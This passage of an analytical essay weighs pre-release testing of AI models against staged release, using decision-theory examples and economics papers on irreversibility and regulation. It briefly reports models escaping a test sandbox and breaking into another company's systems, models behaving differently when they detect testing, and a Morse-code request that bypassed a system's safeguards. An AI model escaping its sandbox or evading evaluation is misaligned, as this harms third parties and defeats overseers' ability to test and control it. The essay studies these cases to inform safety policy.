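Running half of the test for A may not give the developer half of its value. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays completed benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) to find how much of each benchmark evaluators must run before they can safely say which of two agents is better. They needed to run 15 per cent of one benchmark and 90 per cent of another, and for a third even 95 per cent was not enough. In one case, running the cheapest tasks first could miss the evidence needed for the decision.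 These benchmarks compare agents rather than test for harm, but a half-finished harm test could also leave a developer without enough evidence to decide.

### What the table assumes

The table treats each harm as if it had its own release decision. This would be roughly right if the harms came from four separate products, or from four features the developer can switch on one at a time. If all the harms come from one model with one release date, each test affects the value of the others.

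One large harm that nobody can test for takes away most of the value of testing for the others. Suppose a single model carries both A and D, the two harms are independent, and nobody can test for D. Releasing the model now would bring 10 − 8 − 8 = −6, so without a test the developer should shelve it. If the test for A comes back clean, a late release is still worth only 9 − 8 = 1, because D remains. The test for A is then worth 0.92 × 1 = 0.92, instead of the 6.28 it is worth when A is the only harm.

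Two tests can also be worth more than the sum of their separate values. If a model carries two harms like A and the developer tests for only one, the gain is again 0.92. Testing for both, with a single delay, gains 0.92 × 0.92 × 9 = 7.62. Adding the second test therefore gains 6.70, more than the test for A is worth by itself. A developer with one release decision should compare whole sets of tests, since a ranking of single tests can be misleading.

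The table also assumes that every test causes the same loss from delay, 1, whether it takes two staff-weeks or eight. That may be reasonable if a team of four can finish the longer test in two weeks. But if users lost only 0.25 from the delay of a quick test, the break-even share would drop from 0.13 to about 0.03, and testing for harm B would produce a gain of 0.49 instead of a loss of 0.20. Where delay does great damage, testing may not be worthwhile at all.

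Finally, the table leaves out any damage that running a test might cause. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a test that did cause damage. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Testers should subtract the expected damage from the value of the test. If the test for A had a 1 per cent chance of causing a harm of 100, its value would fall by 1.

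### Testing value and waiting value

"Testing value" already has another meaning in environmental economics. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) uses it for the gain from learning by developing part of a resource. For example, drilling destroys some land but may reveal whether there is oil under the rest, and deeper drilling makes an answer more likely. Waiting value is the gain from information that arrives with time whatever the planner does. The two values add up to the total gain from learning.

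The value of a test before release is closer to waiting value than to testing value in Attanasi and Montesano's sense, because the developer learns without releasing anything. Their testing value corresponds to a staged release. In the shared example, if the information is certain to arrive, waiting value is 6.28, the same as the value of the test.

Attanasi and Montesano show that learning by development can discourage development. Suppose that keeping a forest this period costs 0.3, and that next period the forest is equally likely to be worth 1 or to be a burden of more than 1. The planner has an even chance of finding out which in time. Clearing trees raises that chance, by up to a third if the planner clears them all.

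By their formulas, a planner who could learn only by waiting would clear the whole forest, while one who could also learn by clearing would clear 65 per cent. Clearing that much raises the chance of an answer to about 72 per cent, which is high enough to justify keeping the remaining trees until the answer comes. If keeping the forest cost only 0.2, the effect would reverse. The planner who could learn only by waiting would keep every tree, and the one who could also learn by clearing would clear 35 per cent.

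Testing, like waiting, is worthwhile only if its value covers its costs. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) models a firm deciding whether to adopt AI and finds that a pilot project is better than waiting exactly when its value to the firm exceeds its cost. This result is more a useful reminder than a discovery, because it follows almost directly from the model's setup.

### Tests that make mistakes

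Real tests miss some harmful models and raise false alarms about some harmless ones. Suppose the test for A catches 80 per cent of harmful models (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate), and the developer releases the model only after a clean result.

| What happens | Probability | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless model, clean result, release | 0.828 | 9 | 7.45 |
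| Harmful model, clean result, release | 0.016 | −91 | −1.46 |
| Alarm, no release | 0.156 | 0 | 0 |

The total is about 6.0, compared with 2 for releasing at once. The value of the test is therefore about 4.0, down from 6.28 for a perfect test. Missed harms account for 1.46 of the drop and false alarms for 0.83.

The same error rates reduce the value of a test proportionately more when the harm is correctable. A false alarm about C is as harmful as one about A, because either way users lose a harmless model. The value of the test for C would fall from 2.68 to 1.12, a loss of more than half, while the test for A would lose a little over a third of its value. A fully irreversible harm can therefore justify a cruder test. But the test for A would not be worth running if its sensitivity fell below about 25 per cent with the same rate of false alarms.

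False alarms may be common in tests for dangerous abilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports an argument by Luca Righetti that a model that cannot do the test tasks is probably safe in that respect, while a model that can do them is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well but still be unable to help a non-expert make a weapon. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes a similar problem in cybersecurity. If a task meant to test whether a model can discover software flaws uses a real flaw, the model may look it up online instead.

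Tests can miss harms for several reasons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use and behave differently in them. Testers may also fail to ask in the right way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. The Consensus concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability.

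Gaps in a set of tests also cause misses. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) arrange tests on a scale of danger from 0 to 10 and calculate how likely testers are to notice that an AI model has passed a threshold at 5. In one scenario, where moderately sensitive tests cover the whole scale, the chance that testers never notice is just under 0.1. If the tests become sparse above level 6, perhaps because the testers ran out of money, the chance rises to 0.4. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper's model leaves out false alarms for simplicity. In the shared example, a rise in the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.4 would cut the value of the test for A from about 5.6 to 3.4.

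Testers can often get more accurate results by running more trials, but the number they need rises steeply when the harmful behaviour is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many clean trials a regulator needs before approving a model. Suppose the regulator regards an unsafe release as a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model would misbehave in one trial in 100, the regulator needs at least 915 clean trials. If it would misbehave in one in 1,000, the regulator needs 9,204, and for one in 10,000, 92,097.

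The value of extra testing cannot exceed the value of perfect knowledge. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) describes an engineer who samples demand, and the value of the samples approaches that ceiling as their number grows. For harm A the ceiling is 6.28, however many trials the developer runs. At some point, another week of testing A will add less value than the first week of testing another harm.

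### A trial with 153 novices

Even an expensive and careful test can leave a great deal of uncertainty. The clearest example is the randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which took place in a Massachusetts laboratory. It tested whether language models help beginners with the kind of practical work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Models already scored better than experts on some written biology tests, but nobody had shown on this scale what a beginner could do in a laboratory with a model's help.

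The team recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked through tasks with a harmless stand-in virus. They attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, for a total of more than 22,000 hours.

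Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the first success rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with the models cutting a beginner's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

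The trial was too small because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, which would have given them a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The internet group's actual success rate was 6.6 per cent. At that rate, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12 per cent, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise it to about 17 per cent.

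These percentages are sensitivities, so they can go directly into the shared example. Assume the usual false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and that the developer treats any result that isn't statistically significant as clean. As a test for harm A, the trial as planned would be worth about 5.1. If a model is dangerous only when it triples the odds, the trial as actually run would be worth 3.9. If doubling the odds is enough, it would be worth only 1.2, and the developer would do better with a perfect test for C, even with eight staff-weeks available.

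That way of reading the trial is crude because it considers only whether the result was significant. Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This could reassure a developer worried only about a tenfold increase, but not one worried about a twofold increase, which is within the range.

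Measuring smaller steps also showed that people with language models did better at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, which the final success rates had hidden. Measuring these steps takes little extra effort and can detect smaller effects, although getting further through a procedure is not the same as completing it.

The trial also shows how quickly a slow test can become outdated. Two new models came out while the participants were still working, and the results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session. The team warns against treating the results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models. A developer that must decide on a release within a few weeks could not have waited for this trial, so it would have had no value for that decision.

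### Spending a fixed number of trials

Work on allocating AI tests has mostly tried to find as many failures as possible, since the number of failures is easier to measure than the value of a decision. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) used 70 airline customer-service tasks and 824 recorded attempts at them by an AI agent. They gave each task a fixed impact score of 5 if it involved an irreversible action, 3 or 4 if it changed a booking in some other way, and 1 if the agent only had to look something up.

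They then compared ways of choosing which task to run next. The best method when few trials are available keeps an estimate of each task's failure rate and its uncertainty. It draws a plausible failure rate for each task, multiplies it by the impact score and runs the task with the highest product. With 50 trials, this method uncovered 86 per cent of the impact-weighted failures that someone with perfect foresight could have found. Running the tasks in turn uncovered 25 per cent, partly because a third of those trials went to tasks that never failed.

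Most of the improvement came from simpler steps. Favouring tasks that had already failed raised the figure to 67 per cent, and weighting them by impact raised it to 82 per cent. The more elaborate method added only four percentage points at this budget, though it helped more at 300 trials.

The scores act as an irreversibility premium, but nobody derived them from ρ. An irreversible action gets a 5 whether or not someone would catch the mistake before it did much damage. A larger problem is that the method gets full credit for finding the same failure again. If a task with an impact of 5 has failed in ten trials out of ten, the method will favour it for the eleventh. That trial has almost no information value, because the task is almost certain to fail again and the result is very unlikely to change a decision. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not always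 tell a developer more, and they did not consider the cost of each trial when choosing which to run.

By contrast, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends stopping once the estimate for a task is precise enough and spending the savings where uncertainty remains, including on rare events. The savings could be large, since a single task in some agent benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. This approach comes closer to measuring the value of a test, but that value also depends on whether resolving the uncertainty could change the release decision and how much harm that change would prevent.

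### Where to get the numbers

The calculation needs a probability of harm, an irrecoverable share and the accuracy of the test. A published starting point is probably easiest to find for the probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, collected over three rounds of questions. According to the study, its participants specialise in AI risk but have no track record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. It also notes that some harms, such as security breaches, are easier to picture than gradual social changes, which could distort the severity ratings.

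These estimates also concern broad kinds of risk, so a developer has to adjust them for its own model. It can start with the previous model's results and a quick preliminary test. If the previous model came close to being dangerous and the new one is much more capable, the developer's probability estimate should be well above the experts' average.

Nobody seems to have published estimates of ρ for AI harms, so testers will have to make their own. One way is to draw a timeline of the damage. Suppose a kind of fraud would do its damage evenly over 20 months if nobody intervened. If the developer would notice and withdraw the model after two months, ρ is 0.1 and the fraud resembles harm B. If that took ten months, ρ would be 0.5 and the fraud would resemble harm C. ρ would equal the break-even share of 0.13 if it took about two and a half months.

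The timeline has to include later damage that is already bound to happen when the model is withdrawn. If criminals have copied thousands of people's personal details by then, the later thefts also count towards ρ. If the damage grows as more people use the model, less than a tenth of it will occur in the first two months. Withdrawing a model with published weights may have little effect, and ρ will be close to 1 unless some other defence can stop the harm.

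The best evidence about a test's accuracy comes from trying it on models whose abilities are already known. Testers can measure how often it detects a dangerous ability in a model that certainly has it, and how often it wrongly reports that ability in an older model that certainly lacks it. For trials with human participants, testers can calculate the sensitivity in advance, as Hong and colleagues did, but the calculation is only as good as the guess about how many people will succeed. Hong's team ran pilot tests and still expected far more success than it found, which suggests that larger pilots may be needed to check that guess.

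### Checking whether the ranking survives

All these inputs are uncertain, so a tester should check whether other plausible values would change the ranking. The simplest way is to vary one input at a time. With perfect tests and the same probability for every harm, the values are as follows.

| Probability of harm | Test for A | Test for B | Test for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.82 | −0.80 | −0.08 |
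| 0.05 | 3.55 | −0.50 | 1.30 |
| 0.08 | 6.28 | −0.20 | 2.68 |
| 0.12 | 7.92 | 0.20 | 4.52 |

With eight staff-weeks, harm A ranks first in every row. The ranking per staff-week is less stable, because harm C leads only if the probability is above about 0.03. Harm B is worth testing only if the probability is above 0.10.

In practice, some harms will be more likely than others. If A had a probability of 0.04 and C had a probability of 0.08, the test for A would be worth 2.64 and the test for C 2.68. A developer with eight staff-weeks would then have no reason to test the irreversible harm first. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of two about the probability of a rare event, so the case for starting with A is weaker than it appears from the original table.

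A break-even value is often easier to defend than a point estimate when the inputs are this uncertain. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) calculates a break-even value for choosing materials by their electronic properties. Where existing data left the choice unclear, a further measurement was worth making if it cost less than 20.7 per cent of what a wrong decision would cost. The figure stayed between about 19.5 and 21.9 per cent across most ways of dividing the data, so a laboratory could rely on it without knowing its exact costs. AI testers can similarly ask whether they are confident that ρ is above 0.13, rather than whether it is 0.4 or 0.6.

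It also helps to know which uncertainty is worth reducing. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* uses the value of information for this, ranking each uncertain input by how much knowing it exactly would improve the decision. By that standard, the ρ of harm B deserves little attention, even though it is close to the break-even share. If ρ were 0.15 instead of 0.1, testing would be the better choice, but only by 0.16.

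The accuracy of the test for A matters far more. In the version based on the novice trial, raising the test's sensitivity from 36 to 73 per cent adds 2.7 to its value and puts A back ahead of C. Before committing eight staff-weeks to A, the developer should spend a few days finding out how often the test detects a model already known to be dangerous.

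## When release teaches more than waiting

In most of the calculations so far, the developer can learn while holding the model back. Arrow and Fisher's planner finds out next period what the redwoods are worth, whether or not anyone has started logging, and the developer in the shared example learns from a test that needs no users. But some facts about a model may come to light only once people use it. A developer that delays release to learn those facts will gain nothing by waiting.

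### Freeman's challenge

Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, raised two objections to Arrow and Fisher. He argued that quasi-option value could be negative even when information arrives regardless of development, and that when only development produces the information, the prospect of learning favours developing. Fisher and Hanemann, in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1987), rejected the first claim and accepted the second, though they doubted that it applies often.

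In Freeman's model, a planner can develop any share of a resource in each of two periods but cannot undo any development. Developing all of it in the first period brings a known gain of B₁ in that period. In the second period, it brings either a further gain or, with probability p, a loss of L. If the planner preserves the resource at first and then learns which outcome development would bring, the planner avoids the expected loss, pL, but gives up B₁. The net benefit of preservation is therefore pL − B₁, which is negative if B₁ is greater than pL.

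According to Fisher and Hanemann, Freeman mistook this quantity for quasi-option value. Quasi-option value leaves out B₁, because it compares a planner who preserves and learns with one who preserves and doesn't learn. If the uninformed planner would later develop the resource, quasi-option value is pL, which cannot be negative.

In the shared example, when the probability of harm is 0.01, quasi-option value is positive (0.91) but the net benefit of holding back is negative (−0.09).

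Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax, a notional charge that corrects the planner's calculation. At the usual probability of 0.08, a developer that ignores the possibility of learning from a test values releasing now at 2 and releasing late at 1, so it releases now. Subtracting the quasi-option value of 7.28 from the 2 reverses the decision. At a probability of 0.01, the quasi-option value is too small to change the decision.

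Freeman's point that development can be a source of information is harder to answer. Fisher and Hanemann call learning independent when information arrives without development, through time or separate research, and dependent when only development produces it. They show that independent learning strengthens the case for preservation, but they agree that dependent learning strengthens the case for at least some development.

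How much more we learn by developing than by waiting depends partly on whether development is the only source of information. It may be for an oil company that has to drill to find oil. But Fisher and Hanemann, like Fisher and Krutilla, thought research could answer most questions about wild land.

The best choice also depends on how much development the planner needs in order to learn. Freeman assumed that any development, however small, reveals everything. Under that assumption, the planner should develop a very small amount and wait for the answer, unless developing everything at once is better. If information builds up gradually, an intermediate amount may be best.

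For each harm, an AI developer has to determine whether anything short of release would reveal it and how large a release would be enough. Economists who model AI regulation have mostly assumed the answers, and their differing assumptions explain much of their disagreement.

### Learning that comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that learning is independent of adoption. In its model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster that would damage every sector using it. The damage would grow with the technology's capability, and some sectors would be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely.

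The important assumption is that the disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Society would therefore learn just as much if nobody adopted it. Since early adoption also risks trapping a sector, it is best to start where the damage would be smallest and add other sectors as confidence grows.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster at 20 per cent and its average arrival time at 20 years, and assume that half of the adopting sectors could not switch back. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, full adoption takes almost 60. A faster-growing technology calls for slower adoption in this example because its capacity for damage grows along with its benefits.

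The assumed pace of learning accounts for much of this delay. On their figures, 20 years without a disaster would lower its probability only from 20 to about 8 per cent. If learning were ten times as fast, two years would lower it as much.

Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed that learning does not depend on adoption mostly for simplicity. They acknowledge that early adoption might make learning easier or add to the risk, and suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors first would be worth studying.

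Acemoglu and Lensman also propose a version of the regulatory sandbox, which lets firms try a new product within set limits. Sectors with low potential damage could adopt the technology freely, while the others would have to wait until a fixed date. They prove that some sandbox of this kind is better than no regulation. The sandbox limits what people may use the technology for, so a developer could imitate it by switching on a model's least dangerous features first.

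### Learning that comes with use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In the model, a planner chooses how widely people will use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place. The planner therefore learns nothing if no one uses AI, and learns for certain whether it is harmful if adoption is complete.

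Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 10 in each period. The planner values the second period at 0.9 of the first. Without any learning, they should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 10 per cent. (The results below come from Gans's payoffs, since two formulas in his January 2024 draft contain slips in the algebra.)

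If the planner can reverse adoption, the prospect of learning raises the limit to about 17 per cent. At a 15 per cent probability of harm, for instance, full adoption brings an expected loss of 0.5 in the first period. But there is an 85 per cent chance that AI proves harmless and brings a benefit worth 0.9 × 1 in the second, an expected gain of 0.765. Because this gain exceeds the early loss, the planner adopts AI to learn whether it is harmful.

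If adoption is irreversible, a planner who can learn from use should begin with partial adoption in cases where one who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI fully or not at all. When the probability of harm is 8 per cent, a planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt fully, but one who can learn should begin at about 65 per cent adoption. At 11 per cent, the planner who can learn should begin at about 44 per cent, while the other would not adopt AI at all.

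Gans compares these cases with what he calls lab learning, in which researchers have a fixed chance of detecting the harm however many people use AI. The table shows how each kind of learning changes adoption in the first period, compared with no learning. An optimist is a planner who would adopt AI if there were no learning, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| Source of information | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
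|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower for an optimist; faster for a pessimist, unless very pessimistic |
| Laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

The lower right-hand cell contains Acemoglu and Lensman's result, so Gans disagrees with them about the facts rather than the logic. The right assumption depends on the harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model helps beginners with virology. They would find it much harder to test there whether AI will change how much effort students make, because that depends on how schools, teachers and other students respond. Gans makes a similar point about social media algorithms, which may look harmless in a short study but still change behaviour once millions use them.

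### How many people to include

A trial can be any size between no release and full release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out how many people it should include. They assume that a trial with n users produces an answer with probability (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that would make an answer certain and α sets how quickly information builds up. If κ is 100,000, a trial with 25,000 users has a 25% chance of producing an answer when α is 1 and a 50% chance when α is 0.5. As α approaches 0, even a tiny trial is almost sure to produce an answer, as Freeman assumed.

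If the expected harm is small, the developer should release the product to everyone at once. Otherwise, the best number of users is

n = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ. N is the whole population. Λ is the expected gain per person from deciding later with the information, divided by the net cost of exposing one more person now. With a population of a million, an α of 0.5, a κ of 100,000 and a Λ of 0.1, the best trial has 25,000 users.

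Developers who choose their own trial sizes run trials that are too large. Their Λ is too high because they count only a small part of the harm to other people and because, Guerreiro and colleagues assume, they are more optimistic than the public. A developer with a Λ of 0.15 instead of 0.1 would include 56,250 people, more than twice the right number.

Making developers pay for the damage they cause would not fully solve this, because optimistic developers expect to pay very little. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator limit the size of the trial, then use the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the product. As a precedent, they cite the sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened in 2015, which let firms try new services on small groups of customers. More than 50 financial regulators have since done something similar.

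These results depend on the assumptions that the developer can fully reverse the first release and that harm rises in proportion to the number of users. Both suit financial services better than dangerous models. Guerreiro and colleagues also use "beta testing" to cover both trials with real users and red-teaming, in which hired experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. This simplification is harmless if damage is always proportional to exposure, but if a single user could cause a catastrophe, it matters a great deal whether a trial involves trusted experts or the public.

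### A release to one user in twenty

The shared example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the developer releases the model to 5 per cent of its users, and that this reveals for certain whether the model is harmful. If it is harmless, the other 95 per cent get it late, and the total benefit is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 9 = 9.05. If it is harmful, the developer withdraws it and nobody else ever gets it. To keep the sums simple, assume that a harmful model brings its first users no benefit. (Counting that benefit would add only 0.04.)

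If the harm scales with exposure, 5 per cent of the users suffer 5 per cent of it:

0.92 × 9.05 − 0.08 × 5 = 7.93

If one exposure can cause the whole harm, limiting the number of users does nothing to limit the damage:

0.92 × 9.05 − 0.08 × 100 = 0.33

| Plan | Harm scales with exposure | One exposure can cause the whole harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Release to 5 per cent, then to the rest if harmless | 7.93 | 0.33 |
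| Perfect test first | 8.28 | 8.28 |

When the harm scales with the number of people exposed, the staged release is almost as good as a perfect test and better than the imperfect test in the last section, which gave an expected result of about 6.0. When one exposure is enough to cause the full harm, staging is worse than releasing to everyone at once, because the harm is just as large and most users have had to wait.

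Releasing the model to a small group first doesn't prevent an epidemic if the one person who would start it isn't in that group. The trial shows no harm, the developer releases the model to everyone and the epidemic follows. Depending on how likely the group is to include such a person, the plan is worth between 0.33 and 1.05, still less than 2. Restricting the trial to trusted users has the same weakness, since they won't show what a malicious user would do.

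A warning that comes before the harm would change this result. The developer's staff might notice someone trying and failing to get help with a pathogen, and withdraw the model in time. If they did this in half the cases where the model was dangerous, the staged release would be worth 0.92 × 9.05 − 0.04 × 100 = 4.33. It would be better than immediate release if they succeeded in more than about 21 per cent of those cases.

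An irreversible harm can still be limited by the size of a release. A model that gives bad medical advice may cause deaths, but releasing it to 5 per cent of patients would expose only those patients to the risk. A developer could reasonably use a staged release to learn about this harm if doctors or relatives would quickly trace the deaths to the model. Irreversibility alone therefore does not justify insisting on a test before release.

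The figure of 7.93 also assumes that the trial is certain to reveal the harm. If the chance is only even, the value drops to 4.49, because the developer sometimes releases a harmful model to everyone after the trial. If the chance is below about 14 per cent, releasing to everyone at once would be better. On Gans's assumption, a release to 5 per cent of users would have only a 5 per cent chance of revealing the harm and would be worth 1.39. The developer would then do best to start with about half of its users, but that would be worth only about 3.1.

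A small trial can miss a rare harm. If a developer has a million users, a trial with 5 per cent of them includes 50,000 people. That trial has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one case of a fault that affects one user in 10,000, but only about a 5 per cent chance if the fault affects one in a million. A trial of any size can miss a harm that develops slowly if it ends too soon.

A staged release can therefore replace a test only for harms that grow with the number of people exposed and that the developer can observe before the next stage. Any other harm needs a test before release, if a useful one exists.

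### Sandboxes and speed limits

Regulators can require a staged release as well as allow one. A sandbox, for example, limits how many people use a product and for how long. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, explains sandboxes by comparing two mistakes, blocking a safe product and approving a harmful one. If wrongly approving the product would be far worse than wrongly blocking it, the regulator should forbid it. If the reverse is true, the regulator should allow it. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor. A sandbox keeps the harm from a mistaken approval low enough for the regulator to monitor the product and learn.

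Kaivanto doubts that this reasoning extends to general-purpose AI models. Their possible uses are so varied that nobody can list them all or estimate how much harm each mistake would do. People can also run some of these models on their own computers and pass them across borders, which makes it hard to keep a trial small. A sandbox for a single product built on such a model, like a tool for checking insurance claims, would avoid much of this difficulty.

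In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a rule that could apply to a whole technology. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can stop but cannot scale back. The firm and its regulator learn both from release, as the technology grows, and from waiting, as time passes, and the firm may know more than the regulator. Some facts may emerge only with both scale and time, such as a side effect that appears after many months of wide use.

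The firm's interests also diverge from society's, because it may bear only part of the damage if the technology is harmful, or take an outsized share of the gains if it is good. The regulator doesn't know exactly how large this divergence is, or what the firm has privately learned.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may have scaled up the technology by each date. The firm can do as it likes below the cap. The regulator sets the cap at the level they would choose if they controlled the technology themselves, using only what they know. They adjust it as information arrives, so reassuring news allows faster growth and bad news can stop growth altogether.

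Their first theorem compares rules by how badly society could do under each one, across every way the firm could be learning and every degree of misalignment the model allows. It shows that no other rule in the model, including any tax, has a better worst case than the speed limit.

Part of the reasoning is simple. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator's best option is to choose the path directly, and the cap does this. If the firm knows more, it can use that knowledge only to go slower than the cap. Since the firm is more willing to gamble than society, any news bad enough to make it hold back would worry society even more. Society is therefore at least as well off when the firm chooses to slow down as it would be if the firm went as fast as the cap allows.

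The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to the rule. A firm that expects the regulator to change a policy later may slow down or speed up to influence the change. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator could not switch to another rule that is never worse and sometimes better. They prove that when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that offers the best worst-case guarantee. A regulator could therefore adopt it without binding themselves to it in advance.

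These theorems support a type of rule but do not establish how strict it should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits, who should set them and how to enforce them. The rule with the best worst-case guarantee may also differ from the one with the best average result. In their basic model, harm starts at zero and grows smoothly as the technology does. But if the first user could cause all the harm, a low cap would be of little use, and the regulator would do better to keep the cap at zero until a good test had found no such danger.

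They also show that their results hold if time brings remedies as well as information. While the technology's growth is slow, researchers may find ways to make it safer, which may be harder once it is widely used. Slow growth can then be worthwhile even when the regulator expects to learn little from it.

### The developers' case

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued briefly for gradual deployment in a 2025 interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote. He expected serious short-term problems in cybersecurity and biology, and thought some long-term risks would be hard to imagine precisely. But he thought "the only way" to deal with such risks properly was to release products and learn from what happened.

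This argument has considerable merit because testers can look only for problems they have thought of, and users often find others, like the Morse code loophole mentioned earlier. Gans adds that regulators have a stronger reason to respond to harms that appear in real use, because those harms are plainly real.

Experience also gives the developers some support. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that call premature in hindsight because later systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. The next month, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In any case, a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about rare catastrophes.

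Altman's "only way" is too strong, particularly for biology. The trial with 153 novices did not depend on releasing anything, and developers could have learned more from a larger trial without exposing the public. Learning from release is also most dangerous in biology, because a single user might do the most damage there.

The argument for staged release is much stronger for harms that nobody has foreseen. No one can design a test for them, so a staged release may be the only way to discover them before everyone has the model. It will work if the harms are visible and scale with the size of the release. If one of them is sudden and catastrophic, neither a test nor a staged release is likely to stop it.

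Tests and staged releases can also make each other more valuable. In the last section, the test for harm A was worth only 0.92 when the same model also carried harm D, which nobody could test for. Suppose that D scales with exposure and that a release to 5 per cent of users would reveal it. The developer tests for A and, if the result is clean, releases the model in two stages. Even if the second delay lowers the benefit for the remaining users from 9 to 8, the plan is worth about 6.4. Without the test, the developer would still have to shelve the model, because the staged release would not contain A.

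## When irreversibility argues against waiting

Holding a model back can also have irreversible effects. A patient whom the model would have helped in March may die before the developer finishes testing in June. In the shared example, this loss is small because delay removes only 1 of the 10 units of benefit. If delay destroys much more, releasing and waiting are both partly irreversible, and it is no longer obvious which should require the stronger justification. Economists ran into this problem in the 1990s when they applied the theory to climate change.

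### Sunk costs and lasting pollution

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time, so a government that waits to learn how much damage warming will do may learn it too late to prevent it. But if the government acts at once, power companies might scrap coal plants or buy expensive equipment to cut emissions, and nobody can recover that money if the damage turns out to be small.

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) weighs these two mistakes against each other. The risk of lasting damage is a reason to emit less today, while the risk of wasted equipment is a reason to invest less in pollution control. According to the summary in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, working paper 1998, journal version 2000), Kolstad found that if cutting emissions involves no sunk spending, faster learning means lower initial emissions,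 as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would have predicted. If some of the spending is sunk, the effect can go either way.

A companion paper, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* (1996), examined the question with a model of the climate and the economy and found no significant effect from the build-up of greenhouse gases. It also suggested that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves the government more flexible.

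Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, left sunk spending out of their model and still could not confirm the irreversibility effect. They showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails the standard conditions for determining in which direction the prospect of learning should change policy. When they added learning to an empirical climate model, the prospect of better information was usually a reason to cut emissions less now.

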